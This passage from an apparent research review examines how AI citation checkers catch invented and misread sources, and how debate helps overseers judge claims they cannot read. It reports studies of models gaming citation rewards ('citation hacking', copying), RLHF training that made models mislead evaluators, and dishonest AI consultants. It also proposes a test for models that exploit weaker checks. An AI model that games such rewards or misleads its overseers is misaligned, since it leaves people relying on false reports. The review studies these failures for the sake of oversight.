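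That result depends on which errors were in the test. In 431 of the 949 incorrect citations, the passage contained nothing to support the claim, and the models recognised this category more reliably than any other. The remaining 518 were closer to the source, with changed numbers, reversed findings and claims that were too broad or too narrow. The least accurate model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made about 75 wrong decisions. Even if all of them were missed errors among those 518, it would have missed only about 14%. Current models therefore seem good at recognising a misreading once they have the right passage. But annotators created these errors deliberately, mostly using machine-learning papers, and natural errors may be less obvious.

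### One checker tested on both errors

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested the same AI agents on both invented and misread sources. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements in which language models had tried to state a case's main ruling. The agents had to find the errors in a test set of 390 items.

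Each agent could take up to 30 steps per item. It could look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of court opinions), open an opinion and search its text, or search the web. After each step, it updated a record of which citations, quotes and descriptions it had confirmed.

The table shows the share of each kind of error that the agents found:

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Four other models |
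|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Changed the volume, series or page to an implausible value | 100% | 58–97% |
| Mismatched case name | Combined the name of one case with the citation of another | 97.1% | 53–94% |
| Misrepresented content | Changed the description of the ruling, or used a wrong one from a language model | 84.0% | 50–56% |
| Misquote | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 82.6% | 33–67% |
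| Wrong page reference | Changed the page number | 18.2% | 16–26% |

Checking whether a source exists should expose the errors in the top two rows. Going by the percentages, GPT-5 missed 2 of 99 such errors and 21 of 131 misrepresentations. The gap was wider for three of the other models, whose recall was 35 to 47 percentage points higher for nonexistent cases than for misrepresentations. The exception was Qwen3-8B, a small model that found little more than half of either kind.

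These results support the view that misreadings are harder for machines to catch, but the invented cases may have been unusually easy. The researchers gave them implausible citations, such as a volume in a series that does not exist, while language models tend to produce plausible ones. The misrepresentations may have been easy too. In the full dataset, 258 of the 416 were written by language models given only a citation and a year, so some probably bore little relation to the case. The rest were subtler. For example, one sentence stated that members of the US Parole Commission could be sued when they acted under a particular Washington, D.C. statute, and the altered version replaced the statute with the Eighth Amendment.

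OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has released much stronger models since. GPT-5 had a smaller gap than the three mid-range models, so the gap may be smaller still in newer models.

GPT-5's advantage seems to come partly from reading more. It spent 46.6% of its steps searching inside opinions it had already opened, while Qwen3-8B spent 16.4% of its steps that way and about half looking up citations. When GPT-5 had no tools and relied on memory, its overall recall fell from 82.8% to 63.1%. The 82.8% is probably a little high, because the rates in the table imply about 77% and the scoring method can count two flags on the same error twice. The agent also ran out of steps on more than a third of the items, often after repeating searches that had already failed, so a higher step limit might have helped.

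### Whether misrepresentation is the hardest error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude that misrepresentation "remains the hardest to detect across all systems", but their detailed results do not support this. All five models did worst on page references, and four of the five found a smaller share of the misquotes than of the misrepresentations.

The agents' low scores on page references are due more to missing information than to poor reading. Free databases usually leave out the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers, so the agents often had no way to check them.

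In principle, software should catch misquotes easily. In one example, the researchers changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". A language model reading for meaning could easily overlook the change because the meaning stayed the same, but a simple text search would find that the words were not in the opinion. Such searches raise false alarms, for instance when a line break splits a word in the source. Allowing for formatting differences is much simpler than judging meaning.

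Among errors other than page references and misquotes, misrepresentation is the hardest for four of the five models to find. The exception is again Qwen3-8B, which found slightly fewer of the mismatched names than of the misrepresentations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's claim is therefore reasonable for errors that require judgement.

### Why so many flags were wrong

GPT-5's overall precision was 47.6%, the highest of the five agents. Some false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database, which lacked 129 of the test set's sound citations. GPT-5 flagged 24% of those citations as errors, and Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66%.

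GPT-5 did better because it often looked elsewhere. One brief cited a case by its number in Westlaw, a commercial database, and CourtListener had no record of that number. GPT-5 searched the web and found a court document, hosted by a University of Michigan project, with the same number and the same party's name. It accepted that the case existed but left the brief's description of it unconfirmed.

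Some of the agent's apparent false alarms may have been correct. The researchers assumed that the original briefs contained no errors of these kinds. When they rechecked the agent's flags on nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotes, they found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers and corrected the answer key. They did not describe a similar review of its flags on misrepresented content. Medical authors misquote about one source in six, and if lawyers make similar errors, the agent may have found real misreadings that were marked as sound in the answer key.

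### How subtle planted errors are

A November 2026 test had a better result. ScientistCrew, the team of paper-writing agents described earlier, includes a citation auditor that compares each citing sentence with the cited paper's abstract. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) planted five wrong citations in a finished paper and ran the auditor three times. It caught all five every time and raised no false alarms on six sound citations.

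The planted errors were not very subtle. Nguyen and Bagci kept each sentence but changed the paper it cited. For example, a sentence about robust loss functions, which limit the effect of bad training data, was changed to cite a paper about correcting the loss. The wrong papers came from the same field, so a reader could not have dismissed them at a glance, but reading their abstracts was enough to spot the error. None of the planted errors cited the right paper but misstated a figure, left out a condition or exaggerated a finding.

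Five errors are also too few to show that this auditor is better than GPT-5 was in the legal test. A checker that catches 84% of misreadings would catch all five in a random sample about 42% of the time. Repeating the test on the same five errors shows that the auditor is consistent, but gives little evidence of how it would handle others.

Nguyen and Bagci's work on a second auditor suggests that planted errors can make a checker look more accurate than it is. This auditor compares a paper's claims with the paper's own results. When they exaggerated six claims, for instance by calling an insignificant difference significant, the auditor caught all six in every run. Two people then read five finished papers and found five claims that went beyond the evidence. The auditor caught only three of these, and flagged 24 of the 173 claims the readers had accepted. The test covered overstatements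 of a paper's own findings, not misreadings of a source, but a support checker has to recognise the same kind of exaggeration.

The two readers also checked 82 citing sentences in those papers and found one whose source only partly supported it. That is reassuring about the papers, but one error is too few to measure how well an auditor finds natural misreadings.

### Sources that a checker cannot open

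A checker's recall is usually measured on sources it can read. In the legal benchmark, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson altered a citation only if the case was in CourtListener, so the 84% recall excludes cases that the agent could not look up there. Mocan and colleagues' tool obtained the full text of 57.6% of the references it tried to retrieve. A checker that could open that share of sources and caught 84% of the misreadings in them would catch about 48% of all misreadings, assuming misreadings were equally common in the sources it could not open.

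An abstract can only partly substitute for the full paper. ScientistCrew's auditor marks a citation as "unverifiable" if the claim depends on the body of the paper. This is better than guessing, but the overseer still has to check those citations.

Missing sources also affect existence checks, as the false alarms on Westlaw citations show, but access can be improved. Court opinions are public in the United States, yet the federal records system charges by the page and commercial databases can charge up to $100 a search. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. A Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case existed took only "a simple search on CanLII". CanLII would also give a support checker the full text of the decision.

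### When people disagree about the right answer

Researchers score support checkers against human judgements, which are sometimes wrong or open to dispute. If 4% of the judgements in a test were wrong, a perfect checker would score 96%. The models in Liu and colleagues' test score close to that, so some of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the human judgements.

Liu and colleagues measured whether their annotators agreed on the type of error, not on whether there was an error, so that agreement does not settle how reliable the key is. A machine-learning expert later reviewed the labels both annotators agreed on, and accepted all of them in the larger of two samples but only 83% in the smaller.

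Some disagreements between the checker and the annotators are about what counts as an error. One citing sentence referred to "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus detected the difference but accepted the citation, calling the phrase "a minor typo". The annotators counted it as an error because garbled technical terms can be a sign that software has reworded the text. Both positions are reasonable. An overseer who wants the stricter standard can give the checker an explicit rule.

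### Whether citations sway AI judges

People trust an answer more when it has citations, even random ones, and citations might sway an AI judge's verdicts in the same way. Researchers could test this by showing a judge the same unsupported claim with and without a citation and comparing the verdicts. None of the benchmarks described here included that comparison.

Nguyen and Bagci saw a related effect in ScientistCrew, which keeps a ledger of the claims that a study's data support. Its claim auditor matches each sentence in the paper to a ledger entry. One paper stated that wrong training labels can make "a linear classifier" less accurate, although the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The auditor matched the sentence to the entry on logistic regression and approved it, but flagged it when reading the finished paper without the ledger.

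The ledger entry was accurate and on the right topic, but narrower than the sentence. A misread source is often narrower than the claim that cites it in the same way. The case suggests that a judge can check wording less carefully once it has found something relevant, though one sentence is weak evidence and a ledger entry is not a citation.

Nguyen and Bagci responded by making the ledger list what the study had not tested. The auditor then caught four of the five exaggerated claims, up from three, and flagged 21 acceptable ones, down from 24. They wrote the new rules after seeing those five claims, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers. A support checker could likewise check what a source leaves out before deciding whether it supports a claim.

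### How many of the flags are right

A checker with good recall can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 citations, of which 50 are misreadings. A checker with 84% recall, which GPT-5 had on misrepresented cases, would catch 42 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 950 sound citations, it would raise about 48 false alarms, and only 47% of its roughly 90 flags would be right.

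The assumed 5% false-alarm rate may be too low. ScientistCrew's claim auditor flagged 12% of acceptable claims even after the improvements. In the legal test, the agent's precision and recall imply about 300 false flags on roughly 1,000 sound citations, or 30 per 100, although several flags could concern the same citation. The next table keeps recall at 84% and changes only the false-alarm rate. The last column assumes a person takes 15 minutes to review each flag.

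| False-alarm rate | Misreadings caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Time to review all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 10 | 82% | 13 hours |
| 5% | 42 | 48 | 47% | 22 hours |
| 12% | 42 | 114 | 27% | 39 hours |
| 30% | 42 | 285 | 13% | 82 hours |

Reading the source for all 1,000 citations would take 250 hours, so even the worst of these checkers would save time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the overseer would do less than a tenth of that work. If they recognised every misreading among the flagged citations, eight misreadings would remain uncorrected, or about 0.9% of the citations nobody had reviewed. But people who find mostly false alarms may start to dismiss flags without opening the source.

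When invented sources are rare, false alarms make up an even larger share of an existence checker's flags. At the 0.14% rate in the re-audited survey papers, 1,000 references would contain one or two fabrications. A checker as accurate as CiteAudit was on real-world references would probably catch them, but it would also flag about 50 sound references, so only 2% or 3% of its flags would be right. These flags usually take less work to resolve than a support checker's, because the reviewer only has to find the cited work. At ten minutes each, they would take about nine hours in total, compared with 22 hours for the support checker's flags.

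## Whether checking that sources exist leaves more misreadings behind

Checking that sources exist removes invented ones, so most of the remaining errors will usually be misreadings. It is less clear whether such checks also lead AI systems to misread sources more often. Models adapt to how developers score their citations, but the clearest side effects in training experiments have been copying, very short answers and refusals.

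### Filtering and adaptation

Suppose a draft has ten invented and ten misread citations, and checking that the sources exist removes 95% of the inventions and none of the misreadings. This leaves an average of 0.5 invented citations and ten misread ones, so the draft improves from 20 errors to 10.5. Through this *filtering*, misreadings, which the check can't find, rise from half of the errors to about 95%, although their number hasn't changed.

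*Adaptation* is a change in what the system writes. A developer might reward a model during training for citing sources that exist, or have it write several drafts and keep the one with the fewest failed lookups. Misreadings increase if the model starts citing real but unsuitable sources for claims where it would once have invented one. The last row below shows the result if it does this for six of the ten inventions.

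| | Invented | Misread | Misreadings as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Filtering only | 0.5 | 10 | 95% |
| Filtering and adaptation | 0.2 | 16 | 99% |

Misreadings make up nearly all the errors in both of the last two rows, so adaptation shows up only in the number of misreadings, not in their share of errors. In some AI-written work, misreadings outnumber inventions by ten or fifteen to one, but filtering out inventions could produce that ratio without any adaptation.

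Choosing the draft with the fewest invented sources leaves more misreadings only if drafts with few inventions tend to misread real sources more. If inventions and misreadings occur independently, the chosen draft will have an average number of misreadings. An author can also introduce a misreading by hand, by replacing an invented reference with a real one and leaving the sentence unchanged.

To separate the two effects, researchers could train copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards. The first copy would be rewarded only for correct answers, the second also for citing sources that exist, and the third also for citing sources that support its claims. The researchers would then read the sources for a random sample of claims and count the misreadings per 100 claims, since the reward may change how many citations a model adds. Comparing old and new commercial products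 would not separate the effects, because their models, search tools and instructions have changed together. None of the studies described below ran this experiment.

### Why search tools leave the reading to the model

A model without a search tool has to write references from memory, and can easily produce a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. A search tool gives it real titles and addresses to copy. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to work out which paper a passage should cite. The model must choose a paper that it has already retrieved and that the Semantic Scholar catalogue lists. This rule prevents the model from citing a nonexistent paper, but it can still choose the wrong one.

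Requiring cited sources to exist could turn inventions into misreadings, even without training the model. If the search misses the right paper and the system cannot leave the claim uncited, it has to attach a paper that may not support the claim. But search tools also give the model the source's text, which should help it describe the source correctly, so misreadings could increase or decrease overall. Legal research tools still misread cases they had retrieved, and in one test, deep research agents' citations supported fewer claims as searches grew longer, even though the links kept working.

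A model may also look for a source only after it has an answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there. The page exists and mentions the right city, so the citation would pass a lookup and perhaps a quick glance.

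Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built to answer questions with citations, would cite a document because it contained a phrase from the model's earlier answer. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, added each one to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

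The 57% reported by Wallat and colleagues is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation. They conclude that up to 57% of citations were added to fit an existing answer, but the test did not measure the model's ordinary citations, and some of the relevant documents may have supported the answer anyway. A citation added afterwards can also be sound, since a page stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany supports that claim wherever the model learned it. The experiment shows one way misreadings could arise in a system with access to real documents, but not how often they do.

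### Training on human approval

The worry about adaptation is at least five years old. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to search the web and answer questions with quotes from the pages it found. The software accepted a quote only if the words were on the page. People compared pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which they would prefer. The best version of the system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

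Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw "early signs" of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's implicit assumptions, but did not measure whether training had made it more common. They also reported that the model's false statements were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information, not wild inventions. Filtering alone could explain that, because the software had already ruled out invented quotes. Raters found subtle errors hard to spot, so their preferences could do little to discourage such errors.

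*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to provide stronger evidence. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve of. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it. With a different reward model, the rate rose from 47% to 70%. The model's accuracy hardly improved. Some of its arguments contained invented evidence, and others misread the passage by using selected fragments to defend a wrong answer.

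In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with how the original study trained its models. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The answering model was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model and gave both the answering model and the reward model the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher rewards no longer came with lower accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown that people would find the corrected model's wrong answers easier to reject.

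The flaw in the original experiment resembles an existence check, because a reward model given an argument without the passage is in much the same position as an overseer who confirms that a source exists but doesn't open it. However, when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose. Their results suggest that a model learns to be right when its judge can read the source, but they don't show that a judge who can't read it will make the model misread more.

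*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a related idea on invented sources. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Twelve openly available models answered 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic subjects. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and the rest were trained further as assistants. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of the assistants' answers with an invented source rose from 34% to 74%. Among the base models, which rarely cited anything, it fell from 9% to less than 1%.

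A simple evaluator that scored only surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the assistants' answers higher in 86% of comparisons, so training with it could encourage models to invent sources. But most of the increase in invented sources had already appeared after the first stage of assistant training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. The assistants may have invented sources simply because they were instructed to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that testing for it properly would require changing the reward during training.

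The study was also meant to count real sources cited for the wrong claims, but it found none among 40,840 citations. That is hard to believe, given how often other studies find misreadings. The original procedure accepted any citation that a database confirmed as real, without checking what it supported. A later correction re-examined 6,852 doubtful citations but still counted no such cases. The results therefore can't show whether models that invent fewer sources misread real ones more often.

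### Training on citation scores

Developers also train models with explicit scores for their citations, and models quickly learn the parts of a score that software can check. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, includes a reward for tidy citations, with markers that match the reference list and no duplicates. The reviewing model's score on this reward rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 training steps, then levelled off. The paper suggests that the remaining 700 or so steps went into improving the model's content. A model partway through such training could produce tidy citations and still describe the sources badly.

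Many citation scores combine whether a source exists with whether it supports the claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a training method for deep research agents, 60% of the citation reward depends on support and 40% on whether each citation matches an item in the agent's store of sources. A report that gives every claim a real but unsuitable citation would earn 0.4 out of 1, and one with only invented citations would earn nothing. An agent that can't find support therefore earns a higher reward by citing a real source than by inventing one, though a source that supports the claim would earn more.

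Even the part of a score that measures support can miss misreadings. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses the same 60:40 split between content and form, tells its AI judge to rate a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source. A statement is partly supported if more than half of it is supported and a small portion is missing from the source or contradicts it. The stock-analysis agent's sentence about Amazon got only the date wrong, so it would probably earn at least partial credit.

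Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, come closest to comparing rewards directly. They trained search agents on questions that require several linked facts. One agent earned rewards only for correct final answers, while another earned more if its cited pages also supported the facts leading to the answer. They then compared the larger agents on questions that all of them had finished, each involving about ten facts.

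| Training | Pages cited | Facts identified in the answer | Facts that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Reward for correct answers and support | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the number of facts per question that an agent included without support. This was 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 2.2 after training on correct answers alone, and 1.6 after training on both correct answers and support. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error. Some of the unsupported facts may have had no citation at all, in which case they were not misreadings. Neither trained agent was rewarded merely for citing real pages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an existence check.

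The same experiments show that agents exploit gaps in a citation score. When Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that supported facts connect to the final answer, a smaller agent learned to collect well-supported facts unrelated to its answer, and its accuracy fell on all four tests. They also counted no more than 20 cited addresses per answer, to stop agents from earning credit by citing everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) penalises irrelevant citations to guard against the same trick, which it calls "citation hacking".

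An agent may also learn to call search tools without relying on the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe agents that do this because their training rewards only the correct format and a correct answer. Their alternative includes an existence check, which gives an agent +1 when its citations are well formed and match retrieved items, and −1 otherwise. They also added two other rewards. For the first, they replace the cited text with something irrelevant and test whether the agent becomes less confident that the evidence is useful. The second scores whether the evidence supports the final answer. When they removed this second reward, training became unstable and often collapsed. That suggests the existence check was not enough to keep training stable, but they did not count misreadings.

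Rewarding models for sentences that their sources support also has side effects. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a question and several passages, and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to copy from the passages. The copied share of its text rose from 39% to 73%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. It earned a nearly perfect reward, but the share of its answers that included the correct short answer fell from 46% to 28%. A penalty for copying made it decline to answer 65% of the questions.

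These models adapted to the score without misreading more. Across four models and five sets of questions, every method that Pham and colleagues compared in full lowered the typical share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves. The best method rewarded only sentences that were supported, not copied, and more informative than the question. It cut the typical error rate by 38% and led the models to write 46% more supported sentences of their own. However, the models received the passages with the question, so they did not have to find sources or decide which one to cite.

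### Honest error and deliberate misdirection

A model makes an honest error when it confuses two dates on a page or attributes a fact to the wrong document. Training can also make certain errors more common without the model recognising them as errors. If raters prefer confident summaries, for example, a model may learn to leave out the conditions a source attaches to its findings. A misreading would be deliberate only if the model recognised that a source does not support a claim and cited it anyway to get the claim accepted.

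None of the studies described here shows a model doing that. Wen and colleagues describe the misleading arguments in their experiment as unintended by the developers, which leaves open what the model recognised. Naboulsi does not claim deception, but did find that a simple classifier could usually tell invented citations from real ones using an 8-billion-parameter model's internal activity. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the activity differs between the two kinds of citation, but not that the model knows which ones it invented. A classifier trained to recognise true and false statements in general did no better than chance on the citations.

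To test for deliberate misreading, researchers could first ask a model whether a source supports a claim, and keep only the cases where it correctly answers no. They would then have it write a report, telling it in some trials that a reviewer will only check that the sources exist and in others that the reviewer will read them. A model that cited the unsuitable sources mainly when it expected the weaker check would be exploiting that check. Honest errors should be about equally common in both conditions, unless telling the model that the reviewer will read the sources makes it more careful. A third condition could control for this by asking for extra care without mentioning how the reviewer will check.

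## Whether an overseer can judge a claim without reading the source

An overseer may have to approve a claim about a text they will never read because it is too long, too technical or behind a paywall. The AI system that made the claim can show them extracts, but it chooses which ones. Researchers have tested this situation with short stories. In the most successful experiments, judges who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 84% to 88% of the time when two opponents chose the extracts, and 74% to 78% when a single adviser did. An overseer can therefore often judge a claim without reading the source, but only if an opponent finds the right passage. None of these experiments used a report with many sources.

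### What a verified quote rules out

A verified quote can't contain invented or altered wording, because software has found the exact words in the source. But the next sentence of the source may retract the point, or the rest of the document may support the opposite conclusion.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system from the AI company DeepMind that supported its answers with quotes. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search, read the pages it found, and wrote a short answer followed by a quote. As the model wrote the quote, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from the page. Without that restriction, an early version of the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time.

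People then rated whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote was enough to support it. GopherCite's answers passed both tests on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the rates rose to 90% and 80%. But the raters judged only the quote and the page's title, so these figures don't measure how often the rest of the page would have changed their minds.

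Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, their model GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentioned the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true. The raters' comments suggest that they often knew an answer was not literally true and accepted the quote anyway.

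An AI can also cherry-pick a quote. A study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other teams failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues suggest adding a second AI agent that looks for quotes against the claim.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. The method was proposed in 2018 and depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for a single answer while the judge asks questions. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when.

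*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, using science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, and a consultant could write and quote twice as much. The judge decided when to end the session. Most of the human debaters belonged to New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions.

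In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI debaters, with both people and AI models as judges. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The debates ran for three rounds, and software marked each quote as verified or unverified.

| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy | No help | With the full story |
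|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 84% | 74% | About 50% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78% | 80% | About 50% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

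With skilled debaters, judges came close to the accuracy they would probably have reached by reading the story. In the debates between people, the quotes judges saw covered only 3.5% of the story on average.

More verified text does not help a judge much if the person choosing it wants to hide something. Consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%), but their judges did worse. Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant.

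GPT-4 is the exception in the table. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, often repeated itself, and argued so badly for wrong answers that judges usually rejected them. Its results are weak evidence about current models. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did the same. If that trend has continued, the gap in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy should be wider with late-2026 models.

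Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, using AI models as both debaters and judges. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. All but the weakest judge were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or with no help, but every judge did best when it read the article. Debate is therefore useful mainly as a substitute for reading when the overseer can't get the text or couldn't follow it. An overseer with access to the source could also give it to an automated tool that checks whether it supports the claim.

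### How much the opponent adds

Consultancy may be too easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who hears both sides ought to do better than one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side. They also object to measuring success by the judge's accuracy. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a judge can match that accuracy without overseeing anything, by believing everything the system writes.

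Their alternative measures how much an AI system gains by telling the truth:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

The agent score difference (ASD) is ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false), where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that instead. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, the ASD is 0.

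The results of Michael and colleagues give a rough version of this measure if we use the share of judges persuaded in place of probabilities. Dishonest consultants won 40% of the time, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones won about 88% of the time, which gives consultancy a score of about 0.8. Debate scores about 1.7, since the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, so having an opponent makes a large difference by this measure too.

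A person who reads a single AI-written report is closer to consultancy than to debate, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. But a real system isn't assigned wrong answers half the time. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 10 of them misreadings, and the overseer judges them as accurately as the judges of human debaters and consultants did:

| | Sound citations accepted (of 90) | Misreadings caught (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
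|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 79 | 6 | 85 |
| Two debaters | 76 | 8 | 84 |

The overseer gets about the same number of verdicts right with a debate as with a lone adviser, but debate catches more of the misreadings and rejects a few more sound citations. Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they looked only at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it believed. A lone adviser persuaded the judge about equally well whether it was right or wrong. When the system faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing that it was wrong and somewhat worse at recognising that it was right. On tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, the lone adviser led to higher overall accuracy because it was usually right.

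### A misleading quote and its answer

A debater can expose an opponent's selective quote. Suppose a report cites the UK competition regulator's page on its Amazon investigation for the claim that Amazon broke competition law. Two AI debaters have the page, and the judge sees only what they quote.

The debater defending the claim quotes the phrase "suspected breaches of competition law by Amazon". Software confirms that the words are on the page. The judge knows that the source is about the right subject and that the regulator suspected breaches. A careful judge will notice that a suspicion is not a finding, but can't tell whether a finding came later.

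The opponent replies by quoting the page's statement that the regulator "has not reached a view" on whether it has enough evidence of an infringement. Both quotes are genuine, and together they describe an open investigation, which does not support the claim. But pages like this grow as a case proceeds, so the statement could be out of date. The judge should ask the first debater for a later passage that records a breach.

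If the debater doesn't produce one, that is evidence too. Let *q* be the judge's initial probability that the page contains such a passage, and let *r* be the chance that the debater would find and quote it if it existed. After the debater fails to quote one, the probability that it exists falls to

*q*(1 − *r*) / [*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)]

With *q* at 50% and *r* at 90%, which is plausible for a short web page and a capable model, the probability drops to 9%. With *r* at 60%, as it might be for a long book, it drops only to 29%. A judge can therefore learn that support is probably absent without having to read the whole source, the hardest part of an ordinary support check. The debater does the searching and has a strong incentive to search well.

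The debater could still argue that Amazon offered commitments to end the case, and that an innocent company would not have done so. The page confirms that Amazon offered them, so quoting it cannot refute the argument. To answer the argument, the judge has to know enough competition law to say whether accepting commitments amounts to finding a breach. Here the judge's lack of expertise matters more than not having read the page.

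The judge can reasonably reject the citation, but can't conclude that Amazon obeyed the law.

### Why the quotes matter more than the arguments

Khan and colleagues tested whether judges relied on the quotes or on the arguments around them by running debates and consultancies in three forms: quotes only, arguments only, and both. AI judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Free text allowed the dishonest side to mislead the judge, even when the judge also had quotes.

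The team warns that its results hold only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Debate thus depends on software to check for invented evidence, which leaves the opposing debater free to focus on misreadings. But this protection was incomplete, because AI judges sometimes believed quotes marked as unverified despite being told not to.

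Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing very capable AI systems will have anything like a quote-checking tool. This is a fair objection to debate as a general method, since much expert knowledge isn't written down in one searchable text. It is weaker for citations, because the disputed claim is about a particular document, and software can check quotes from that document whenever it can get the text.

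How a case is presented can sway people even when the facts stay the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories they had not read. In some debates, one side used professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range about 3 to 14). They worked for both true and false accusations.

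The average effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI models. They also could not show that any one tactic worked by itself. Still, the result fits Khan and colleagues' finding about quotes. It suggests that, as a precaution, an overseer could read both sides' quotes and form a view before reading either side's argument.

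### Errors that no quote exposes

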